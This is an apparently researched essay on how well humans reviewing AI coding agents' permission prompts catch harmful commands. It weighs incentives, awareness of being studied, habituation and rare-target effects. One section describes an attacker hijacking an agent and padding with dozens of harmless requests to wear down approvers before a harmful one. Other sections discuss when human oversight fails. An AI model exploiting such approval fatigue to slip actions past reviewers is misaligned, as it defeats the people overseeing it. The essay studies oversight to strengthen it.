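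Other evidence suggests that people check less when a loss would fall on somebody else or on nobody. In an earlier web-browsing study by Whalen and Inkpen, which Schechter and colleagues describe, many participants did not check whether pages were secure because the data at risk was not their own. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who reported checking its work more closely when the task was important, but less closely when they were rushed or had come to trust the system. One said that when really busy he or she might not even notice the lapse. Higher stakes at work might therefore not lead to more checking, especially because important work often comes with a deadline.

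Role-playing may not distort every security decision equally. Schechter and colleagues caution that a scenario realistic enough for one study may not work as well with a different system or different people. Someone who makes up passwords by a habitual method could easily use the same method for an imaginary account. Stopping at a warning probably depends more directly on what the person would lose by continuing. Approving an agent's prompt may resemble either case. An experienced user who allows test commands by reflex could behave much the same in a study, while someone deciding whether to let an agent delete files might not.

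### What money does to effort and accuracy

Researchers can vary payment more precisely than a person's sense of risk, and have done so in many kinds of task. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that compared no, low or high payment for good performance. The most common result was no change in average performance. Where money did improve performance, this was more often because researchers had introduced a payment than because they had increased one. Camerer and Hogarth chose many of the studies because they happened to know them, and they counted results instead of combining them statistically, so they could have missed small effects.

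In several of the experiments, people put in more effort without a matching gain in accuracy. In one, by Libby and Lipe, people studied 28 checks that an accountant might look for in an audit. Some received a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each item they got right and could win a $5 prize. The group paid per correct item worked about three minutes longer, and the extra effort helped them recall items much more than it helped them recognise them. They recalled 12.0 items on average, compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group, but when both groups had to pick the items out of a list, the averages were 16.3 and 15.8.

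Whether more checking catches more harm therefore depends on what an approver has to work out. Camerer and Hogarth cite another review, by Bonner, Young and Hastie, which found that payment frequently improved performance on detection tasks, such as spotting typing errors, but had essentially no benefit in problem-solving. Noticing that a command deletes a folder the user has just asked the agent to keep is fairly close to spotting a typing error, because anyone who reads both lines can see the conflict. Deciding whether a long script sends private data to an outside server is closer to problem-solving. For someone who cannot read the script, g is near zero and no loss is large enough to make reading worthwhile. Such a person might still gain by asking a colleague or denying the request, but neither requires looking at the command for longer.

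Effort can also make decisions worse. In an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people predicted which students had won honours, using a simple formula that was right 70% of the time if they wished. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents per trial tended to abandon it for their own judgement and got 63%. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth warn that many results of this kind need replication. But it suggests that if having something at stake leads an approver to overrule a classifier more accurate than they are, more harm may get through.

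Most of these experiments involved small sums, so they don't show whether people would perform much better with a lot at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Everyone first answered two questions for a flat payment. The researchers then randomly assigned whole sessions to a bonus of about $1.30 or about $130 for a correct answer on a different kind of problem. The larger bonus was more than the median participant's monthly income.

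In one problem, participants had to estimate the chance that a 40-year-old woman with a positive screening test has breast cancer. At that age, 1% of women have the disease, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who do not. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it test positive, so the chance is 8 in 103, or about 7.8%. Most people guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. An approver has to make a similar calculation when an alarming prompt appears in a job where nearly every action is legitimate.

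Response times were about the same with no bonus and with the small one, but rose by about 40% with the large bonus. Errors barely changed. In five of the six kinds of task, performance did not differ significantly between the large and small bonuses, and people still got between 40% and 90% of answers wrong. The estimates were precise enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. A panel of 68 experimental economists and Harvard students had predicted an average improvement of 25% from the same increase in the bonus.

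The exception was a pair of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball together cost 110 shillings, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, though a quick check shows that it costs 5. The larger bonus improved scores on these puzzles by about 0.2 standard deviations. Of the six tasks, they are probably the most similar to a permission prompt that looks routine but contains a plainly dangerous command, because in both cases the first response is wrong and the information needed to correct it is on the screen.

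The Nairobi experiment is weaker evidence about approvers who do not read at all. Its participants had no other work and averaged between 99 and 425 seconds per question, so the large bonus raised the attention of people who were already attentive. Higher stakes could have a much larger effect on someone who clicks "yes" without looking, because even a brief reading would be a big change.

Nearly all of this research concerns gains. Camerer and Hogarth could not say how losing money differs from earning it because, they report, university ethics committees strongly object to experiments that take money from participants. Researchers could give participants $20 at the start and deduct from it for each harmful action they approve. But some participants would probably regard the $20 as the researchers' money and take risks with it that they would not take with their own.

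### Bonuses and false blocks

Stakes affect both whether people read about an action and how readily they deny it. In experiments with gambles, Camerer and Hogarth found that real money sometimes had no effect on people's choices, but when it had one, it almost always made them more cautious. An approver who could lose something real may therefore deny more prompts of every kind without getting better at recognizing harmful ones.

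The bell-curve model behind d′ shows how large this effect could be. Let W be the approver's cost for blocking a legitimate action. The best threshold, k, is the point where the expected cost of denying equals the expected cost of approving. At that point (1 − p)·W times the height of the legitimate curve equals p·L times the height of the harmful curve. At any point x, the harmful curve is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as high as the legitimate one. Solving for x gives:

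k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)W / (pL)]

Suppose the developer and the bonus-paid tester from the earlier table both read every prompt and distinguish harmful actions from safe ones equally well, with a d′ of 1.8, about the figure for Yan's participants. A false block takes five minutes of the developer's time, worth $8.33, and one minute of the tester's, worth 33 cents. The developer's best threshold gives a catch rate of 73% and a false-block rate of 12%, while the tester's gives 90% and 31%. A study of the tester would therefore overstate the developer's catch rate by 17 points.

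The $20 bonus for each planted action caught does get the tester to read, but the tester is hunting for planted actions, whereas the developer wants to finish a job without losing data. Even someone who cannot understand a command can earn the bonus by denying it, and if false blocks carry no penalty, denying every prompt pays the most. A catch rate measured under such a bonus can show what attentive people are able to detect, provided that researchers also report the false-block rate, but it is a poor guide to what the same people would stop during ordinary work.

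In principle, a payment scheme could copy the developer's incentives for both catches and false blocks. With the figures above, reading is worth three times what it costs the developer, and a bonus of $30 per catch would give the tester the same ratio. To reproduce the developer's threshold as well, the researchers would have to deduct about $1.40 for each false block, on top of the lost minute. But they would need to know the developer's real losses and beliefs about risk, which are much harder to observe than the tester's pay.

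### Flat fees, piece rates and ratings

Most participants in approval studies have simpler pay arrangements. A flat fee pays people for finishing, so those who finish faster earn more per hour. Yan's $10 fee averaged about $55 an hour, but would have come to $100 an hour for a participant who clicked through in six minutes. Hourly pay removes this incentive to rush if it covers the time people actually take. If it covers only the researchers' estimate of that time, it works like a flat fee.

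A *piece rate* pays for each completed unit of work. A tester who earns $5 per coding task and needs ten minutes for each loses 25 cents by spending 30 seconds reading a prompt. Paying for each prompt answered would be worse, because participants would earn more by clicking faster. Camerer and Hogarth describe a review of 47 studies by Jenkins and colleagues. Of these, 41 measured how much people produced, and most of those found that higher pay increased output. The six that measured quality found only weak effects. In an approval study, higher output could just mean that participants answered more prompts per hour.

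The form of payment may matter less than what it rewards. Bonner, Young and Hastie found little systematic difference between flat fees, piece rates, quotas and tournaments across the laboratory tasks they reviewed. But paying an approver per correct decision could have the opposite effect to paying per piece of finished code. Payment for finishing can also attract careless or automated respondents who would read nothing under any payment scheme.

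Ratings can affect testers' income after the session ends, because on many online work platforms a client's rating or rejection affects which jobs a person gets next. If the rating depends on finished code, a tester risks a worse rating by denying a command that the code seems to need, but not by approving a dangerous one. Suppose a poor rating would cost a tester $50 in future work, and each denial makes a poor rating one percentage point more likely. The rating then adds an expected 50 cents to the cost of each denial, which is more than the cost of the minute lost in the earlier example. If the vendor instead rated testers on careful security work, they would have a reason to read the commands. Anthropic has not published its testers' terms, so its 13.6% could reflect either kind of pressure, or neither.

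Researchers could test the effect of low stakes without risking participants' own property by varying the payment within a single study. They could randomly assign participants to either a flat fee or a scheme that rewards catches and charges for false blocks, and give both groups the same prompts and warnings. If the incentive group caught more harmful actions at the same false-block rate, low motivation would have been hiding some of the flat-fee group's ability. If catches and false blocks both rose and d′ stayed the same, the incentives would only have made people more suspicious.

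## Awareness of being studied

A bonus can give participants a reason to read permission prompts, but they still know they are in a study. Psychologists call a change in behaviour caused by this knowledge *reactivity*. In an approval study, four different beliefs can cause the change, and people often treat them as one even though one of them usually has the opposite effect to the others.

| What the participant believes | Possible thought at a dangerous prompt | Usual effect on the catch rate |
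|---|---|---|
| Somebody is watching | "I should look careful" | Up |
| The researchers want a particular result | "They want to see whether people refuse" | Up |
| Part of the study is a trick | "They put this here to catch me out" | Up |
| The researchers have made everything safe | "Nothing can really break" | Down |

A participant can hold all four at once, so nobody can work out the net effect by reasoning alone.

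### Watching, guessing and suspecting

People in experiments can be very diligent. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes informal tests in which Orne's laboratory looked for a task that participants would refuse. Each person received some 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on every sheet, and had to hand over their watch. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In another version, people got cards with instructions to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next, and they tended to continue for several hours. Each group had only three or four people.

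An approver with that much patience would read far more prompts than a developer with a deadline. But participants put their effort into whatever they think the job is. In Yan's study and in Hossain and colleagues' study, the job was to supervise an agent, so wanting to look conscientious probably raised the catch rate. Participants who think the researchers are judging code may put all their extra effort into the code.

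Orne uses the term *demand characteristics* for the cues from which participants infer what a study is meant to show. These include rumours, the recruitment notice, the researcher's manner and the procedure. He argues that most participants want to be a "good subject" and, largely without realising it, act in ways that support what they think the hypothesis is.

One of Orne's experiments concerned sensory deprivation. Researchers had reported that shutting people away from sights and sounds had psychological effects. Orne's participants spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, so they were deprived of very little. One group signed release forms and had a red "panic button". A control group of ten had no button and were told they were controls. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, six of them at a lenient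 10% significance level, and a combined test gave p = 0.001. Signs that the experiment might be frightening had been enough to produce some of the effects.

In an approval study, the direction of this bias depends on what participants think the researchers hope to find. A participant who thinks they hope to find careful approvers will deny more requests. One who thinks they hope to show that people click through everything might do so, although most people would presumably rather look careful. Orne also suspected that very obvious cues can backfire, because participants who see exactly what the researchers expect make an extra effort to be honest.

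A participant can be suspicious without having guessed the hypothesis. Someone who merely thinks that something is wrong with the set-up may distrust every prompt, and will then also have a higher false-block rate.

### The assumption that the researchers have made it safe

Experiments on hypnosis provide vivid evidence that participants rely on researchers to prevent harm. Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, tested an earlier claim that hypnotised people will do dangerous things they would otherwise refuse. They asked students in Sydney to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with a bare hand and throw the acid at an assistant. A sheet of invisible glass protected the students from the snake, and the experimenters swapped the acid for a harmless liquid before the last task.

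Five of six hypnotised students attempted every task, as did all six students who were pretending to be hypnotised. In an ordinary waking group, whom the experimenter clearly expected to comply, five of six attempted both acid tasks. Nearly all who complied said afterwards that they had felt quite safe because they assumed responsible experimenters had taken precautions. University colleagues who were shown the tasks outside any experiment refused even to remove the coin.

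The groups were very small, and the colleagues differed from the students in more than one way. The experimenter's manner also mattered a great deal. In another waking group, where he conveyed that he expected refusal, three of six reached for the snake and only one attempted the acid tasks. In *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, Orne and Holland (1968) explain that when an experimenter tells someone to do something apparently dangerous, he also communicates that it is safe. A permission prompt probably gives weaker reassurance, because it comes from an agent and offers refusal as an option. That reassurance may still matter when the work takes place in an environment built for the study.

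### A tester approves a disk deletion

A tester in a coding study might recognize a command that deletes a disk but approve it because "it is only a study". The software would record a miss, even though the tester noticed the danger and correctly judged that approval would do no harm, as was the case in Anthropic's study. The same person might well refuse the command on a home computer.

This tester has understood the command, unlike a participant who doesn't read it because they have nothing to lose. Another tester could also notice that the command looked staged but make the opposite decision, denying it to pass the test.

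Let a be the number of Anthropic's testers who approved the command only because they were in a study, and b the number who denied it only for that reason. Without those influences the catch rate would have been:

(143 + a − b) / 1,053

If a were 100 and b were 40, the rate would be 19.3% instead of 13.6%. If a and b were equal, the rate would stay the same even if the study had changed many decisions. For people to match the classifier's 937 blocks, a would have to exceed b by 794, so at least 87% of the 910 approvals would have to come from people who recognised the danger and would have refused outside the study. Nearly everyone did comply despite recognising the danger with the acid, but a beaker of fuming acid is much harder to overlook than a line of text.

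An interview after the session can provide part of the answer. A tester who can describe the command before the interviewer mentions it almost certainly read it. The interviewer can also ask what the study seemed to be about and whether anything looked staged. Orne recommends starting with the broadest question, pressing people who answer "I don't know" to guess, and using an interviewer who doesn't know how the participant behaved. He warns that otherwise a "pact of ignorance" can develop, in which participants know that admitting suspicion may spoil their data, researchers don't want to lose the data, and neither pursues the matter.

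Testers who have just approved a disk deletion are tempted to say they knew it was fake, because that is more comfortable than admitting they didn't read the command. Testers who denied it are tempted to play down any suspicion. Interviews could therefore exaggerate suspicion in the first group and miss it in the second.

A participant's decision doesn't show what they believed when they made it. Orne and Holland discuss Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which a researcher told participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks to another person, who was secretly an actor. When Holland ran a similar experiment, three-quarters of the participants said under careful questioning that they hadn't really believed the deception. He told a second group beforehand that something would be "fishy", and a third that the shocks were a tenth of the labelled strength. Neither group's obedience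 differed significantly from that of the unwarned group. Orne and Holland give no group sizes, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

Even an honest interview answer may not establish whether being in a study changed a tester's behavior. A tester may have believed that nothing could go wrong, yet would have approved the same command at home out of habit. Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) met a similar difficulty in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, when they showed full-page browser warnings to 20 students. One student who clicked through both warnings he saw said he was focused on finishing and "probably would have reacted differently" outside the study, but he was predicting his behavior in a situation he wasn't in. Kaiser and colleagues add that other participants may have been unaware that the study affected their behavior, or reluctant to admit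 it.

To test the tester's reason, researchers must change the circumstances behind it. They could tell a random half of the testers that the disk holds the only copy of the code the testers have just written, and tell the other half that a backup exists. If the first half denied more deletions, the belief that nothing could be lost would explain some of the approvals. The comparison would not separate the effect of that belief from the effect of low stakes, because the first half would also be risking their own work.

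### How far a hint moves people

Researchers can measure participants' wish to please them by stating what they hope to find. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) did this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. Most were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to the World Bank's *more experimenter demand effects*. The 11 tasks included sharing money, choosing between risky options and doing tedious work. Some participants read that the researchers expected people to do more than they normally would, such as give more or work more, and others read that the researchers expected less.

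If the unspoken hints in an ordinary study are weaker than these statements, normal behaviour lies between that of the two groups. The range between them averaged 0.13 standard deviations. It was close to zero for effort without performance pay and reached 0.29 in a game where people decided how to respond to a partner's trust. Blunter statements, which told participants "You will do us a favor" by doing more or less, produced an average range of 0.6. De Quidt and colleagues report that Mummolo and Peterson used statements like the milder ones in survey experiments on free speech, partisan news and hiring, and also found modest responses.

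For a yes-or-no decision with catch rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.34 for Anthropic's 13.6% and 0.49 for Yan's 59.6%. If the economic results applied to these studies, the milder hints would shift the catch rate by 4 or 5 percentage points in Anthropic's study and about 6 in Yan's. The blunt request would shift it by about 21 and 29 points, respectively, enough to lower Yan's rate to roughly 30%.

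None of the three permission-prompt studies is known to have asked participants for such a favour, so the smaller figures are the better guess. They are still only a guess, because none of the 11 tasks involved spotting a dangerous command in the middle of other work, where a hint about denials would also remind people to read the prompts. The figures also exclude the effect of being watched, since all of the participants knew they were in a study. Research on that effect in economic games is mixed. De Quidt and colleagues cite two studies in which changing participants' anonymity influenced how they treated others, and another that found little effect.

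Awareness of being studied may distort comparisons within a study less than it distorts the catch rate itself. When de Quidt and colleagues measured how much performance pay increased effort, their estimates under the mild hints spanned a range of only about 11% of the effect. A comparison of two permission prompts could be similarly reliable, provided that both give participants the same idea of what the researchers want.

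### What blinding leaves in place

*Blinding* means withholding information that could change people's behaviour. Anthropic's testers did not know which behaviour was being measured, so it was harder for them to guess the study's aim and act to suit it. They could still feel watched and assume that a test environment was safe.

Orne thinks it inconceivable that people in an experiment would form no hypothesis about its purpose, so if the real purpose is hidden, they may guess wrong. Anthropic says it hired testers for "a coding study", and testers who heard that description may well have assumed that someone would grade their code. A tester who wants a good grade has reason to treat a permission prompt as an interruption. Successful blinding could therefore lower the catch rate, though some of that distraction is realistic because developers at work also answer for their code.

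Anthropic doesn't report asking testers what they thought the study was about. If many guessed its purpose, the wish to do well probably raised the 13.6%. If few did, the safety assumption may have had more influence than the wish to please.

Researchers can also blind themselves to which group each participant is in. The experimenter who gave instructions to the hypnotised students and the pretenders did not know which were which, so could not knowingly treat them differently. Software that shows every participant the same prompt removes much of the risk of unequal treatment, but participants can still guess the study's aim from the instructions.

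### After the first planted action

Blinding becomes harder to maintain after a participant encounters a planted action. Someone who spots an outrageous command may conclude that the study is about such commands and read every later prompt with that in mind. Participants in Yan's study and in Hossain and colleagues' study each faced several planted actions, so their later decisions may overstate how many an unsuspecting person would catch.

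The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows how large the change could be. Participants completed two rounds of three tasks, with one silent defect in each round. Between rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 46 percentage points for the rise, so half an hour of experience may have nearly doubled the success rate or hardly changed it.

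The results may have put participants on guard. One participant reported that, after failing a task that had seemed to go well, they thought "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on.

The improvement in the second round may reflect practice rather than wariness. By then, participants knew the editor and the agent better and had learned what sort of requirement the compulsory checks could miss. Almost everyone did some extra checking in both rounds (92% and 91%), but the share whose checks addressed a relevant risk rose from 50% to 63%, and the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. This suggests growing skill, but it doesn't rule out wariness, because the amount of checking had almost no room to rise and a wary person may also choose better checks. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, which is slightly surprising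 if participants had started to expect traps.

Dissanayake and colleagues balanced the order of the two task sets across participants, so an easier second set is unlikely to have caused the rise. But every participant saw the results before starting the second round. Researchers could withhold the results from a randomly chosen half of participants. A rise in that half would suggest a practice effect, and any additional rise in the other half would come from the feedback, whether it taught them what to look for or made them suspicious.

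Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive, because only six people had the intervening correct task and the tasks differed. If the effect held for permission prompts, putting a few dozen harmless prompts between two planted actions might restore much of a participant's ordinary behaviour.

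### Laboratory remedies and what they cost

A *cover task* gives participants a believable reason to take part. Kaiser and colleagues told students that the study was about search engines, had them look up facts such as the political party of Taiwan's premier, and mentioned neither warnings nor disinformation in the consent form. The students could then encounter a warning while doing something else. However, people cannot fully consent to a test they don't know about, and deceiving employees at their own workplace raises harder questions of consent. Deception also makes later participants harder to fool. Orne quotes one who had concluded that "Psychologists always lie!", and professional testers who have encountered one fake command may look for another in every job.

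*Delayed debriefing* protects the cover story. Kaiser and colleagues revealed the purpose after each student's last task. Waiting until the whole study is over also stops early participants from telling later ones about the deception. Orne and Holland describe preventing this as a formidable task for researchers. Until the debriefing, participants may believe that an agent really tried to wipe a disk, or that approving the command was fine, and they cannot make an informed decision to withdraw. Interviewers should still ask about suspicion on the day of the session, because people soon forget why they answered a prompt as they did.

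A *suspicion check* takes only a few minutes, but the answers are harder to use. Researchers often want to exclude everyone who saw through the deception, yet in an approval study people may become suspicious because they noticed the dangerous command. Suppose 72 of Anthropic's 143 testers who denied the command, and 91 of the 910 who approved it, had said they suspected a test. Excluding them all would leave 71 denials among 890 people and lower the catch rate from 13.6% to 8.0%, partly by removing the most attentive testers. It's better to report the rate both with and without them. Researchers can also use Orne's method of describing the whole procedure to people who don't take part and asking what they think it is for. This shows how easy the aim is to guess, without the participant's own behaviour influencing the answer, but it requires extra recruits.

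Planting one action per person, as Anthropic did, prevents an earlier planted action from alerting the person to a later one, but it requires a much larger sample. If n people each judge m planted actions, and two decisions by the same person have correlation ρ, the decisions are equivalent to about nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. In Yan's study, the 34 people who reviewed everything made 238 decisions about overreach. With a ρ of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, those are equivalent to about 108 independent decisions, so a study with one planted action per person would need about 108 people for the same precision. Such a study also could not show whether the same person catches one kind of harm and misses another.

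A compromise is to plant several actions in random order and calculate the main catch rate from only the first one each participant sees. Later decisions would show how quickly participants become alert. However, with 34 participants, the main catch rate would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

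## Short sessions, rare harmful actions and fatigue

The people who reviewed every action in Yan's study answered 18 prompts, seven of them harmful, and spent less than two and a half minutes on them in total. A developer may answer dozens of prompts a day for months before a harmful one appears. Answering so many harmless prompts could change how people respond, and a short session with frequent planted harmful actions would not show that change.

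People who write about agents usually call this change "approval fatigue", but they mean different things by it. Anthropic uses the term for people who stop paying close attention over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to users who habituate to prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Psychologists distinguish at least four effects, which have different causes and remedies.

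### Four effects of time and repetition

*Fatigue* is tiredness. It makes people worse at everything they are doing, including the coding between prompts, and rest relieves it.

A *vigilance decrement* is a fall in how reliably people detect signals during a continuous watch. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps, and they missed more of these as the watch went on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are fleeting, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A permission prompt also waits for an answer, so the vigilance decrement is a closer match for someone who watches an agent's activity scroll past, ready to interrupt it, than for someone who answers prompts.

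*Habituation* is the weakening of a person's response to a message they have seen many times. Unlike tiredness, it is specific to that message, and part of it lasts into the next day.

The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It can affect a well-rested person seeing a message for the first time if they expect to find nothing.

| Effect | What drives it | After a night's rest | Evidence that would point to it |
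|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Hours of work | Mostly gone | All work gets worse, including tasks unrelated to the prompts |
| Vigilance decrement | Time on watch | Gone, but returns during the next watch | Detection falls with minutes spent watching, even if few messages appear |
| Habituation | Number of times the person has seen the message | Partly remains | A new design restores attention |
| Prevalence effect | Rarity of harmful actions | Remains | Misses rise while false blocks fall, and a run of harmful prompts reverses both |

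Researchers could separate most of these effects by giving testers 50 harmless prompts and then randomly assigning them to one of four groups. One group would see the planted action immediately, one after a half-hour break, one in a redesigned prompt, and one after several obviously harmful prompts. If testers caught the action more often after the break than without it, that would suggest fatigue or a vigilance decrement, while an improvement with the redesigned prompt would suggest habituation. Results from the last group would be harder to interpret because the harmful prompts could also make testers suspect a test.

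The right remedy depends on whether approvers miss harmful actions because they are tired or because such actions are rare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks and tracking how acceptance rates shift with fatigue. Rotation should relieve tiredness, but harmful actions will be just as rare for the next person. A rising acceptance rate could mean that the approver is tired or that the agent has started making better requests.

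### The fall from 17% to 5%

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. If position in the session caused the difference, planting commands early instead of late would more than triple the catch rate a study measures.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic gives no group sizes, but if every tester belonged to one of these two groups, the overall rate of 13.6% would imply that about 300 of the 1,053 testers were in the late group. The 12-point difference would then have a margin of error of about 4 points. If there was also a middle group, the late group could be much smaller, and among 50 testers a rate of 5% would be only two or three denials. Harder commands probably don't explain the difference either, because the classifier's block rate stayed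 flat regardless of session length.

A more serious problem is that each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who reach 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start. Suppose 80% of testers are careful and catch 20% of dangerous commands, while the other 20% are hasty and catch 5%, and these rates stay the same throughout the session. If a representative mix of testers sees the early commands, the early catch rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5%, or 17%. If only the hasty testers reach 50 prompts, the late catch rate is 5%, even though no tester has become less careful.

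Selection could also hide part of a real decline. If bored testers quit early, those still working after 50 prompts may be unusually conscientious, in which case an average tester would have got worse by more than 12 points.

Randomising the position of the planted command could help, but Anthropic says only that the swap came partway through each session, not how it chose the moment. Some kinds of randomisation would leave the problem in place. If the software picks a random minute, a tester who has answered 50 prompts by then is still more likely to be a fast one. If it picks a random prompt number, slow testers may stop before they reach it. It would be sounder to randomly assign each tester in advance to prompt 10 or prompt 60, then compare only the testers who answered at least 60 prompts, so that both groups contain roughly the same mix of fast and slow people.

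scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* provides a rough check of this kind, using data from an informal browser game. It covers more than 40,000 runs in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. The developer grouped runs by the number of commands completed, which compares players of similar speed. In every group, misses fell over the first couple of commands and then rose towards the end.

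Tiredness can hardly explain that rise, because an average run had only about ten decisions. The developer suggests that players may have rushed as time ran out. The game's penalty could also have contributed. An error froze the screen for a couple of seconds, so a mistake near the end could use up the remaining time and become the player's last decision. This would raise the error rate for last decisions even if players made errors at a constant rate.

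Whether the testers' decline was real matters for defending against attackers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to induce approval fatigue. An attacker who has hijacked an agent could send 50 harmless requests before the harmful one. Waiting would cut the chance of being caught from 17% to 5% if people really do become less careful, but would gain the attacker nothing if the decline comes from comparing different people.

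The best number of approval prompts also depends on whether an individual reviewer's attention declines. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who pays less attention with every request. In that model, a system that asks for more approvals can be less safe than one that asks for fewer. The paper presents this as a modelling result, not a finding about people. Anthropic's gradient would support the model's central assumption only if it reflects a decline in the same person's attention.

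### Three weeks of security warnings

The best evidence on habituation comes from a field experiment that followed the same people over time. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) had students download and rank three apps each weekday on their own Android phones. The researchers had built the app store but denied any connection to it. Before each download, a message listed the permissions the app requested. Participants had instructions to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and had passed a quiz on these four permissions.

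Participants rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start but only 64% after three weeks, although they had seen fewer than five messages a day on average. The rejection rate fell to 55% among participants randomly assigned to messages that always looked the same, and to 76% among those assigned to messages whose appearance kept changing.

Boredom with the study, or the discovery that risky apps did no harm, should have affected both groups about equally, so the 21-point difference is good evidence of habituation to the message's appearance. The 11-point fall in the group with changing messages could have any of these causes. Prevalence stayed at roughly one message in three, and five messages a day are unlikely to tire anyone. The results exclude 32 of the original 134 students, who dropped out early.

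The statistical model fitted by Vance and colleagues shows how the loss builds up. For the unchanging design, and leaving breaks aside, the chance of refusing a risky app after n messages is:

1 / (1 + e^−(2.082 − 0.027n))

This gives a refusal probability of 89% at the start and 54% after 71 messages, the average number each student saw. A break of a day or more raised the log-odds of refusal by 0.787, enough to offset the decline over 29 messages. That estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval that runs from no recovery to offsetting the decline over about 59 messages.

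The researchers also measured attention directly in 15 people who viewed warnings in a brain scanner for half an hour on five consecutive days. To distinguish habituation from tiredness, they mixed in pictures that each appeared only once, since tiredness should also weaken responses to new pictures but habituation should not. Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as warnings were repeated. Participants' eyes settled on each warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and about 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to stop the decline over the week.

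Claude Code's permission prompts resemble the unchanging messages because their layout stays the same while the command changes. An earlier online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, cited by Vance and colleagues, is even closer to Anthropic's design. People saw the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession before its contents changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. That is almost the same as the testers' 13.6%, but the tasks were different enough that the match may be a coincidence.

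Habituation probably makes short studies overstate the catch rate of regular users, but how much depends on who takes part. A developer who answers 60 prompts a day passes 71 on the second day, and keeps much of that habituation when a study uses the familiar prompt. Someone who has never used an agent, or who sees an unfamiliar prompt designed for the study, starts with none.

### Cancers that radiologists missed

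The prevalence effect can be large even when people have all the time they need. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared on 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared on 10%, and 30% when they appeared on 1%. Fleck and Mitroff proposed that some of these misses are slips of the hand, because people who nearly always give the same answer tend to give it again. An approver could likewise press "yes" a moment before noticing the danger.

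Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested experts in their normal work. They slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into a hospital's breast-screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

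| | Inserted into clinical work | Laboratory session |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| d′ (approximate) | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Most of the missed cancers were visible enough for the same group of experts to find. Of the 15 missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

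Some of the extra misses reflect a stricter threshold for reporting cancer. With d′ fixed at 1.8, a threshold strict enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would raise misses from 12% to about 17%. The rest of the increase looks like poorer discrimination, but the 20% comes from only 50 healthy cases and has a margin of error of about 11 points. If the true false-alarm rate were 9%, the stricter threshold could explain all of the extra misses. Evans and colleagues also cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not affect discrimination.

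The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real, which would narrow the gap. But knowing that researchers would score every answer may have made the radiologists more careful in the laboratory. The 18-point gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence. The combined gap is arguably more useful for judging how far a laboratory result overstates everyday performance, because most approval studies also have high prevalence and participants who know they are being studied.

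Results from the browser game fit this pattern. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of clearly dangerous ones. About a third of the game's commands were threats, but players also knew that their goal was to find threats, so the difference can't be attributed to prevalence alone.

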